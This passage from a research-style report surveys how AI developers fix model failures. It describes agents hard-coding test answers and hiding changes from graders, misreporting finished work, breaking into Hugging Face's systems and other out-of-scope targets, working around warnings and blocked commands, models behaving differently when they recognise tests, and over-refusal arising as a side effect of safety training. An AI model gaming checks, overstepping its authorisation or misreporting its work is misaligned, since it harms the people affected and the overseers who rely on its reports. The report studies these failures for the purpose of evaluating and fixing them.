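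The government stopped Fable 5 over a method for making it find vulnerabilities, but less than three months later its successor was allowed to find them. Franco found that Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, but this does not show that the change was a mistake, because the attacks covered many subjects and did not test the filters separately.

### Quick reversals and lasting tensions

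Developers stopped the worst behavior quickly when they could undo a distinct change. xAI stopped the posts in less than a day, and OpenAI withdrew its update in about four days. Switching off images of people was simple, and Google took three weeks only because it reacted late. Fable 5's 18-day suspension is not comparable because the government imposed it, and it ended when the government was satisfied.

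Undoing a change also brings back the problem it was meant to solve. Google switched off images of people but still had to decide when a picture should show a variety of them. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but it then had to build a successor that people would like without being flattered. A rollback can't solve these problems because users want two things that conflict in some conversations, and the model has to identify which matters more in each one.

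Better tests before launch would probably have prevented the false historical images and the flattering update, and both companies added such tests afterward. Tests are less likely to settle how strict a biology filter should be, because that depends on how much research a company is willing to block. Six weeks after relaxing Fable 5's biology filters, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with broader biology restrictions than Opus 5 had.

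## Cheating and overstepping by agents, in incident reports and tests

Most of the misbehavior described so far is text that a person can read and disregard. Since 2025, developers have increasingly sold their models as agents that write and run code, operate browsers and use other people's accounts, often for long stretches without supervision. Some agents cheat by getting a task marked as finished without doing it. Others overstep by taking unauthorized actions to help finish the job.

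### Code that only passes the test

Suppose an online shop gives an agent three test cases and asks it to write a function that calculates postage. In one test, a two-kilogram parcel to Norway should cost 14.50 euros. The agent can't get a general formula to work, so it writes a line that returns 14.50 for any two-kilogram parcel to Norway, and similar lines for the other two cases. The code passes all three tests, but the shop will charge the wrong postage for almost every parcel. This is reward hacking in its simplest form. If the grader used in training only runs the tests, this code earns the same reward as a correct solution, and training makes such shortcuts more likely.

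Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reported that the model sometimes returned the expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests to fit its code. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude 4 and said both new models were 65 percent less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks particularly susceptible to them, though only the company had measured the improvement.

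Cheating remained a problem elsewhere in the industry. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR reported that it could not get a usable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating. The estimate would be too long if METR counted cheated tasks as successes, but may be too short if it counted them as failures, because the model might have been able to solve them honestly.

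Sol is not a Claude model, so METR's finding doesn't mean that Anthropic's fix wore off. But Claude still cheats, and Anthropic reports that during some training exercises it hid code changes from the automated grader. Anthropic later gave its models records of such sessions and, without mentioning the hidden changes, asked them to summarize the work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 disclosed the changes 96.2 percent of the time, about as often as Opus 5.5 and more often than the other Claude models tested. In another test, the solution to a programming task was already available to the model, for example in a newer version of the software. Sonnet 5.5 was less likely than Sonnet 5 to use such a solution without telling the user. Both tests measure honesty about shortcuts, which matters because a user who knows about a shortcut can reject the work. They don't show whether Claude takes fewer shortcuts than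 it did in 2025.

OpenAI also found large differences in candor between its own releases. In one test, it gave models a task that normally requires a web search, along with a search tool that didn't work. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's final message didn't mention the broken tool 77.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have checked something it hadn't. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions its products include to discourage such claims, so Sol's users probably saw fewer of them.

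### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and capture a secret text called a flag. OpenAI says that difficult ExploitGym problems were central to the incident. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the exercise's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

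OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened network isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back a large reinforcement learning run until August 28. It also began requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. It extended monitoring to all of the models' tool use, with alerts that page a person who can stop the work. It released Astra on September 3, about seven weeks after the attack.

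OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the incident. Based on later tests, it also believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack. This is only partly reassuring, because those safeguards evidently did not protect the evaluation where the attack began. Developers often switch safeguards off in such tests to see what a model can do, so the remaining protections are the model's own restraint and the isolation of the test environment.

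Astra was released seven weeks after the incident, which makes it a good test of fast iteration. However, OpenAI attributes Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining and more careful grading during reinforcement learning, so the release date doesn't show that the company fixed the model in seven weeks.

### From Sol to Astra

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
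|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside the task | 55.4 | 0 |
| Worked around a warning | 64 | 19 |
| Tried to get around a reviewer that had blocked a command | 5 | 0 |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52 | 0 |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office tasks | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| Falsified data labels (Apollo Research) | 36 | 0.17 |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3 | 29.2 |

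(Percent of runs. OpenAI ran the first five tests itself.)

The first test imitates the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took especially hard ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the software around the exercise, which the agent had no permission to attack. In one version, the agent could steal the flag by exploiting a flaw in an internal registry of software packages and making itself an administrator. Sol made a substantial attack on the planted targets in more than half of its runs. Astra never did. It solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 percent of runs and failed without cheating in the rest, which is how an agent should behave when a task is too hard for it.

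OpenAI built this test after the incident and says it did not create training exercises to match it. Training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, so the result suggests that the effect of that training carried over to an unfamiliar opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI adds that the test provides limited evidence about other work because it covers only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises.

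OpenAI built the tests of warnings and blocked commands only after Astra's training had finished, so it can't have trained the model on them. In the first, an agent doing office work meets a barrier such as an access-denied error, and it fails if it looks for another way to do what the barrier prevents. In the second, a separate model has classified a command as unsafe and instructed the agent not to try anything similar. Sol failed this test mostly by trying a similar command again. Astra had no failures on it, which is a good result, but it still worked around almost one warning in five in the first test. OpenAI notes that the warnings mostly involved low stakes and that its other safeguards would plausibly stop many of these attempts. It also says that finding no failures in such tests does not establish that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

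The improvement also varied within the same generation. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI trained on the same types of data, failed on warnings only modestly less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the message-board test, it followed improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information, in 11 percent of the runs in which it found the board, while Astra followed none.

In the office tests, OpenAI gave the models ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, though every task had a safe solution. The bad outcomes included unauthorized purchases and leaks of private data. The table gives the rates without the confirmation policy, the instructions OpenAI's agents receive by default about when to stop and ask the user. With the policy, Sol's rate of bad outcomes was 8.0 percent and Astra's was 3.0 percent. The policy alone removed more than half of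 Sol's failures, so customers who switched to Astra gained less than the table suggests.

### Serious flags in simulated use

OpenAI's most realistic comparison used 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. As in OpenAI's replays of chat conversations, Sol and Astra each wrote a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model then rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

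Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above, and Astra received 34, which is 53 percent fewer. If each flag had been equally likely to go to either model, a split this uneven would have occurred by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.46 percent of tasks with Sol to 13.62 percent with Astra. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

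OpenAI gives examples of how Astra still overstepped. Asked to find out why notifications were arriving twice, it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Another user asked for fake accounts in a test workspace. When Astra was denied access the normal way, it opened an administrative connection and wrote the accounts directly into the database. The warnings test measures this second kind of fault, which Astra committed here in a reconstruction of real work.

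Serious flags were rare, at about one in 1,600 tasks for Astra, but that rate would produce about 600 flags in a million tasks. OpenAI cautions that its staff use Codex differently from its customers, so the results are better evidence about internal risk than about the public product.

Longer assignments add a risk that single tasks don't have. On September 29 OpenAI announced dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle a stream of tasks over days or weeks. In one test, a dot completed an initial task, several related tasks and a final one in the same environment, while the limits of what it was allowed to do often changed without anyone saying so. OpenAI found moderate violations of those limits in 8.6 percent of samples with five intermediate tasks and 19.7 percent with ten. It found no severe violations. A moderate violation might be editing a shared document or using one task's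 information in another. The increase matters because such agents are sold on their ability to keep working.

### Where Astra did worse

AISI, the UK institute whose jailbreak tests appear earlier, found the clearest evidence against a general improvement. It placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been switched on by accident. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install. According to The Next Web's account of AISI's September 28 report, a pre-release Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers completed such an attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 percent. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the models could not reach real systems.

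Some of the attacks took patience. For example, Astra created fake identities and made honest contributions to an open-source project so that its developers would later accept malicious code. Astra's ability to carry out such attacks may help explain why it did worse than Sol, since an attack counts only if the model completes it. Astra is much better at hacking, and Sol may have started attacks that it couldn't finish. Even so, an increase in completed attacks matters more to a victim than an improvement in the model's restraint on some other test.

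The wording of the task greatly affected how often Astra attacked outside targets. In an earlier count by AISI, which OpenAI published in the Astra card, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But a prohibition protects only against actions that someone has thought to prohibit.

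In a subset of runs likely to provoke a violation, Astra's written reasoning addressed the permitted scope every time, but Astra still often exceeded that scope. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81 percent of cases. In 27 percent, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after identifying them as automated in its reasoning.

The honeypot result and AISI's result can both be accurate. OpenAI penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in training, and planted targets inside an exercise may resemble the penalized cases more closely than an open-source project on the internet does. If so, the correction after the Hugging Face incident worked on a close copy of that incident and much less well on a related danger. Alternatively, Astra may have attacked in AISI's test because it recognized the simulation. In its reasoning, it often considered that possibility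 and sometimes identified real inaccuracies. AISI says it does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks. It also notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped, so a model's belief that nothing is real offers little protection.

### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had raised concerns about deception and shown that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had presented Astra's respect for its scope as one of the main improvements over Sol. OpenAI's tests caught the fault before release, unlike with GPT-4o's flattering update, so the company's process had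 improved. But the improvement in respecting scope had not carried over reliably to the next version.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly tests of agentic work, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined.

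In OpenAI's own tests, the next public release mostly respected barriers as Astra had, but was somewhat less reliable at reporting obstacles. This decline matters because Astra had improved so much over Sol on a closely related test, the one with the broken search tool. An agent that respects a barrier but doesn't mention it in its report leaves the user believing the work is complete.

thezvi takes a gloomier view of the stable scores and argues that they mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading and the challenge harder as models improve. The argument has some force because GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor. But unchanged scores are also what a lasting fix would produce, and the published results can't distinguish between the two.

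### Claude and its boundaries

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In its Risk Report the following month, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend, from very low to low. It said recent incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. Anthropic had learned that its earlier confidence rested on weaker evidence than it had thought, but it did not claim to have measured a decline in its models' behavior. It kept the estimate at low for the models it released in September and October.

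Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did well on Anthropic's test for this kind of overstepping. A Claude model, acting as an investigator, built scenarios to tempt Opus 5.5 to leave its sandbox, a closed computer environment that gives an agent only the access it needs. Opus 5.5 tried to cross a boundary in 1.5 percent of cases, and Anthropic rated all of these attempts low in severity. The model crossed a weak boundary to read something, stopped when it met a stronger one, and clearly reported what it had done.

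Anthropic believes that recent changes in training had a strong effect, although some tendency to test boundaries remains. The candor of the reports is encouraging, given what happened to GPT-6.2's reports. Still, the scenarios cover only temptations that Anthropic's investigator could invent, whereas the real break-ins depended on unplanned mistakes in setting up a test. The 1.5 percent also can't be compared with any of Astra's rates, because OpenAI's and AISI's tests used different traps.

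### When the model recognizes the test

These tests are useful only if the model behaves in them as it would in real work. Models' growing awareness of being tested makes this doubtful. In the simulated Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1 percent of its Astra samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest.

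Apollo also ran the data-labeling test in the table above, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognized so many of the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

To check whether Astra did better than Sol on the simulated Codex tasks because it suspected a test, OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had written that it might be in one. Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation, but the check can't account for suspicions that a model didn't write down. Astra's written reasoning also reveals less about its misbehavior than Sol's does, so the monitor may have missed more of Astra's faults.

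Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on November 3. They compared six models' behavior on the warnings test with the same models' behavior in similar situations from real Codex use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually worry that models will behave better when they recognize a test. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real cases.

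Success apparently depended most on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs in which they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in 22.8 percent of runs in which they guessed that the test measured resistance to prompt injection. A plausible reason is that a model looking for injected instructions could mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it. What a model learned from one safety test may therefore have made it fail another. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they tested only six models and could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

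The finding makes the fall from 64 to 19 percent between Sol and Astra harder to interpret. Sol's rate may exaggerate how often it ignored warnings in real use. Part of Astra's improvement could also come from guessing the test's purpose more accurately, which would do little for users. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that models that scored better on the test also tended to respect warnings more often in production, so the test may rank models correctly even if its percentages are wrong.

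OpenAI now supplements fixed tests with auditing agents, which use a lot of computing power to search for misbehavior and change their approach after each response from the model being tested. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into new fixed tests, but concedes that evidence strong enough to justify confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. For example, a test setting that looked real to one model may look artificial to its successor.

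Outsiders have also begun to examine the tests. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which Transluce staff would work at OpenAI and study how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the other participants. Public data can't settle whether Astra improved as much as OpenAI's figures suggest, but these groups' access could help.

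### Old failures and new ones

Cheating by agents looks like an old failure in a new setting. The coding agent that hard-codes the postage to Norway passes its grader without solving the user's problem, much like the chat model that praised the cold-soup café. False reports of finished work resemble both hallucination and sycophancy. A developer that has reduced flattery in conversation still has to deal with agents whose training rewards apparent success.

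Overstepping is harder to trace back to chat. OpenAI attributes most of the misbehavior it sees in coding to overeagerness to complete the task, combined with a tendency to treat anything that isn't clearly forbidden as allowed. AISI's results with two sets of instructions fit the second part of that explanation, since a clearer prohibition cut the rate of attacks from 12 percent to 0.4 percent. An overeager chatbot could also go too far, but it had no credentials to misuse and no database to write to, so its developers had little reason to train it to judge what it was authorized to do.

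Coordination between agents has even less precedent. In a sample of Sol's runs on the planted-target test, 43 percent included speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them. For Astra the figure was under 4 percent, and in 0.2 percent of runs it arguably tried to make contact. OpenAI is still developing tests for this behavior. Its published figures don't cover agents working for the same user in the same session, though staff have noticed those communicating too.

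The planted-target result is the best evidence that cheating and overstepping share a cause. Training against cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks seems to have stopped attacks that OpenAI had not specifically trained against. This isn't proof, because OpenAI changed many parts of training at once. Whatever the cause, agents' mistakes affect more people than flattery does. A user who receives a flattering answer can ask someone else, but Hugging Face was affected without having asked the model for anything.

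## Experiments on the side effects of a fix

Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but did slightly worse on Anthropic's measure of "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) says this decline is "potentially linked" to the improvement on sycophancy. A link is plausible, because a developer that penalizes praise for bad ideas may end up with a model that is also discouraging about good ones.

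Comparing the two releases can't establish the link, because many other things changed between them. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 also hallucinated much less, resisted misuse better, took fewer risky actions on its own initiative and mentioned being tested far more often. The training behind any of these changes could have affected its tone. In conversations about disordered eating, Claude Opus 5.5 was warmer than Opus 5 and made fewer unfounded claims about the user, which suggests that developers don't have to choose between warmth and accuracy. That comparison has the same weakness, so it doesn't show that warmth makes a model more accurate.

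To find out whether a fix causes a side effect, researchers have to start from one model, train copies that differ only in the fix, and compare them. Most use small models and train them more simply than a developer would. These experiments can show that a fix can cause a problem, but not that it did in a particular release.

### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what happens when a developer makes a model friendlier. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to be warmer, with more empathy and validation but the same facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open-weight models (8 to 70 billion parameters) on the rewritten replies.

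The original and warm models answered the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest on trivia, at 4.9. The paper's abstract lists increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average effect on a plain question.

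The effect was larger when users disclosed feelings or mistaken beliefs. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

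Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but the effect fell only to 7.0 points after the team adjusted for length. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations does not by itself make a model much less accurate.

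The cold models are not a perfect control, however. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a reply to the study, reasonably argues that the comparison also needs a neutral model, trained on the same data without any particular tone. Training on the conversations might lower accuracy somewhat while a terse style raises it, which would make the cold models seem unharmed and exaggerate the effect of warmth. But the warm and cold models learned from the same conversations, and the warm ones consistently made more errors. A neutral baseline could change the estimate of how much harm warmth does, but not the difference in errors between the two styles.

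Instructing a model in its system prompt to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. A developer that makes a model warmer after complaints that it is cold, as OpenAI did after launching GPT-5, therefore has reason to retest factual accuracy as well as sycophancy, and to include emotional messages in the test. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two remedies, which they did not test: rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

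### Safety training and harmless requests

An older experiment, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), varied the amount of safety training. Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA model on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus up to 2,000 examples of safe replies to harmful requests. A few hundred of these examples made the model much safer and hardly affected its general abilities. With too many, it began to refuse harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. Since the models differed mainly in the number of safety examples, this is good evidence that the examples caused the refusals. It also suggests that a small number of examples can provide most of the safety benefit with few side effects.

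How much a fix appears to increase refusals of harmless requests depends heavily on which requests a researcher tests. Representation rerouting, a method of making models harder to jailbreak, trains a model to divert the internal activations that normally lead to harmful text. In an informal check on Llama 3, it raised refusals from 4 to 38.5 percent on prompts from OR-Bench, the collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On 200 ordinary prompts from WildChat, refusals rose only from 5.5 to 9 percent, an increase of seven prompts that could be due to chance.

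As with the filters that block biologists, a fix that adds few refusals on average can still add many for people with unusual but legitimate questions. Models also rank differently on the two collections. Claude 3 Opus refused 9 percent of the OR-Bench prompts but 20 percent of the WildChat ones, partly because it wouldn't write stories about copyrighted characters. Llama 3 with rerouting refused far more often than Opus on OR-Bench and far less often on WildChat. WildChat is a better guide to how often ordinary users meet a refusal, and OR-Bench is a better guide to whether a fix has made a model worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

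### Covert actions and awareness of tests

Some side effects make a fix harder to measure. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that a user would want. The models learned to reason about written principles against deception before acting. On tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

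The trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested. To find out whether this affected their behavior, the researchers altered the models' written reasoning. The models took covert actions less often when the reasoning described the situation as a test and more often when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, though the fix probably did more than teach the models to recognize tests. Users can notice when a model becomes colder or refuses more, but it is much harder for them to notice that it behaves well mainly in situations that look like tests.

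The same concern applies to Sonnet 5. Anthropic found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behavior only modestly.

### Fixes with no measured cost

In other experiments, researchers reduced a misbehavior and found no side effect. In 2023 Wei and colleagues at Google tried to reduce sycophancy with artificial training examples. In each one, a user gave an opinion on a simple claim, such as that a film review was positive, and the model was asked whether the claim was true. The user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer. After brief training on these examples, Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated users' opinions less often on other kinds of questions, and their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. But those tests didn't measure whether the models had become discouraging,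 so the experiment doesn't rule out the problem that Anthropic noticed in Sonnet 5.

Researchers have also tried to reduce hallucination by changing the reward for declining to answer. Suppose training gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*c* for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than abstaining only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty (*c* = 0), the model should always guess. With *c* = 1 it should answer only when *p* is above 50 percent, and with *c* = 3 only when *p* is above 75 percent.

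For example, a model might have a 90 percent chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 20 percent chance on each of another 60. If it answers every question, it will get about 48 right and 52 wrong. With *c* = 1, it should skip the 60 hard questions, leaving about 36 right answers and 4 wrong ones. It loses about 12 right answers and avoids about 48 wrong ones. Most users would welcome that trade, but it works only if the model can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong.

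*TruthRL* (2025) used a reward of this kind to train open models from the Llama and Qwen families. This cut false answers by more than a quarter compared with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The result supports the argument in OpenAI's essay on hallucination that models guess because training and leaderboards reward guessing.

### Ten failures and an automated search

The broadest experiment is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), conducted with Anthropic. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucination and deception. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote down a method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A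 separate program then scored the model on three to five tests of the failure. The program also tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected any model that had clearly become worse.

For each of the ten failures, the agents found methods that reduced it. The best method for each failure also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case. Most failures remained far from solved. For sycophancy, for example, the best method closed 26 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

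The fixes probably also made the models slightly worse at following explicit instructions, such as a required format. Scores for this fell in all ten experiments, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of the failures. No single drop was statistically clear, and the check could reliably detect only losses of about 11 to 13 points or more. But if the scores had only been fluctuating at random, all ten would have fallen about once in a thousand times. That estimate is too low because some experiments shared a starting model, but a drop in all ten is still hard to dismiss as chance.

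Chen and colleagues also examined which parts of a method reduced sycophancy. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning, as Wei's team had, they closed at most 6 percent of the gap, even though they could choose the training examples freely. They reached 19 percent when they could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. This matching can train the model to answer as it would have without pressure from the user, or keep it close to its original behavior on other tasks.

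Ordinary fine-tuning did reduce one form of sycophancy. It closed 37 percent of the gap on a test of biased feedback when the agents could freely choose the examples, but only 1 percent on ELEPHANT's forum posts, in which users describe their own questionable conduct. With no restriction on methods, the agents closed 33 percent of the ELEPHANT gap. Each setup was run only once, but the difference between the two tests under ordinary fine-tuning resembles the record of released models, where developers have reduced open flattery more convincingly than the tendency to take a user's side.

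### What the agents gained by refusing more

The team also had agents work on ten kinds of harmful behavior at once, because fixing one at a time can't show whether the fixes conflict. Twelve agents spent a week on GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve spent a week on Qwen2.5-72B. A model was rejected if it became significantly worse on any of the ten behaviors, refused more harmless requests, produced gibberish or showed more awareness of being tested.

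The ten behaviors hardly conflicted with each other. Of 340 trained versions of the smaller model, 116 improved on all ten, as did 141 of 227 versions of the larger one. Setbacks on single behaviors were common but small. The rule against significant setbacks applied to only two versions of the smaller model and none of the larger.

The conflict was with helpfulness, since over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections of the smaller model and 84 of the 90 rejections of the larger one. The smaller model's version with the highest safety score was among those rejected.

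| Behavior | Best accepted version | Highest-scoring rejected version |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful tasks | 9.4 | 43.2 |
| Misinformation | 11.8 | 17.8 |
| Sycophancy or encouraging delusions | 16.7 | 64.5 |
| Deception | 22.9 | 48.6 |
| Child safety | 37.8 | 30.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 42.5 | 73.7 |

(Percent of the gap to a perfect score that training closed, for six of the ten behaviors in GLM-4-32B, from Chen and colleagues.)

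The rejected version did almost four times as well on sycophancy, perhaps because a model that won't discuss a plan can't flatter the person who proposed it. Anyone who looked only at the ten safety scores would have chosen that version. Even the accepted version may refuse slightly more than the original. Its average over-refusal score was 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.011 for the original, a difference just small enough to pass.

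The team then tried the approach on a model close to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. It was trained on only about 2,400 examples and passed the checks for over-refusal and test awareness. A large joint improvement is therefore possible in a strong model, at least on failures that researchers can already measure.

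### When a fix worsens another behavior

One-sided training data is a common cause of these tradeoffs, and may be why Llama 2 refused harmless questions containing words like "kill". In sycophancy training, if the user is wrong in every example, a model can learn never to change its mind, even when a user has caught a real mistake. The title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes this risk. Wei's examples avoided it by making the user's opinion irrelevant to the answer, so training didn't reward always agreeing or always disagreeing.

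One agent's method against deception shows how precise such data can be. Simply training a model to ignore any text that pressures it to state a falsehood might also teach it to ignore legitimate instructions. The agent therefore wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, and trained the model to affirm the true statement and correct the false one. It also added examples that required the model to follow a harmless formatting instruction. Such care doesn't guarantee that a fix will avoid side effects, since the best method against deception was among the five with the largest drops in instruction-following.

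A fix that only makes a model more or less cautious also produces a tradeoff, as the threshold example showed, but one that helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones can avoid it. Another cause of side effects is a reward that measures only part of what the developer wants. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which gave weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Chen and colleagues reproduced the problem under controlled conditions by having three teams of agents each try to raise a model's score on a single jailbreak test. All three succeeded, but on average the winning models were no better than the original on tests they hadn't been trained to pass. On the jailbreak test HarmBench, models that failed a check for over-refusal had closed 80 percent of the gap, compared with 29 percent for those that passed. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6 percent of harmless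 requests. Improvements carried over better to other tests when the agents used several different tests of the same failure, and the over-refusal check removed the easiest way to cheat, which was to refuse harmless requests as well.

Such checks catch side effects only in the behaviors they measure. The automated study did not measure whether its models became dismissive or discouraging, so a side effect like Sonnet 5's could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic could test its suspicion about Sonnet 5 directly by training two copies of an early version, one with the sycophancy fix and one without, and comparing their "wet blanket" scores.

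None of these experiments shows how long a fix lasts. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model may go through before its next release.

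## Theories of why some failures outlast repeated fixing

A theory of what causes a fault can suggest whether the fault would disappear after many more releases. A developer can change the reward if a model guesses because its training rewards guessing, but more rounds of the same repair may only make a fault rarer if it follows from the way all language models learn.

### Why models make up facts

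The leading explanation of hallucination comes from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining pushes models toward false statements and that accuracy tests then reward them for guessing. The mathematics appeared in 2025, in the technical paper behind OpenAI's essay on hallucination.

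The paper relates writing true statements to the simpler task of recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take it by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The paper proves that

rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

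Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text. A model with a small δ is well calibrated in this limited sense.

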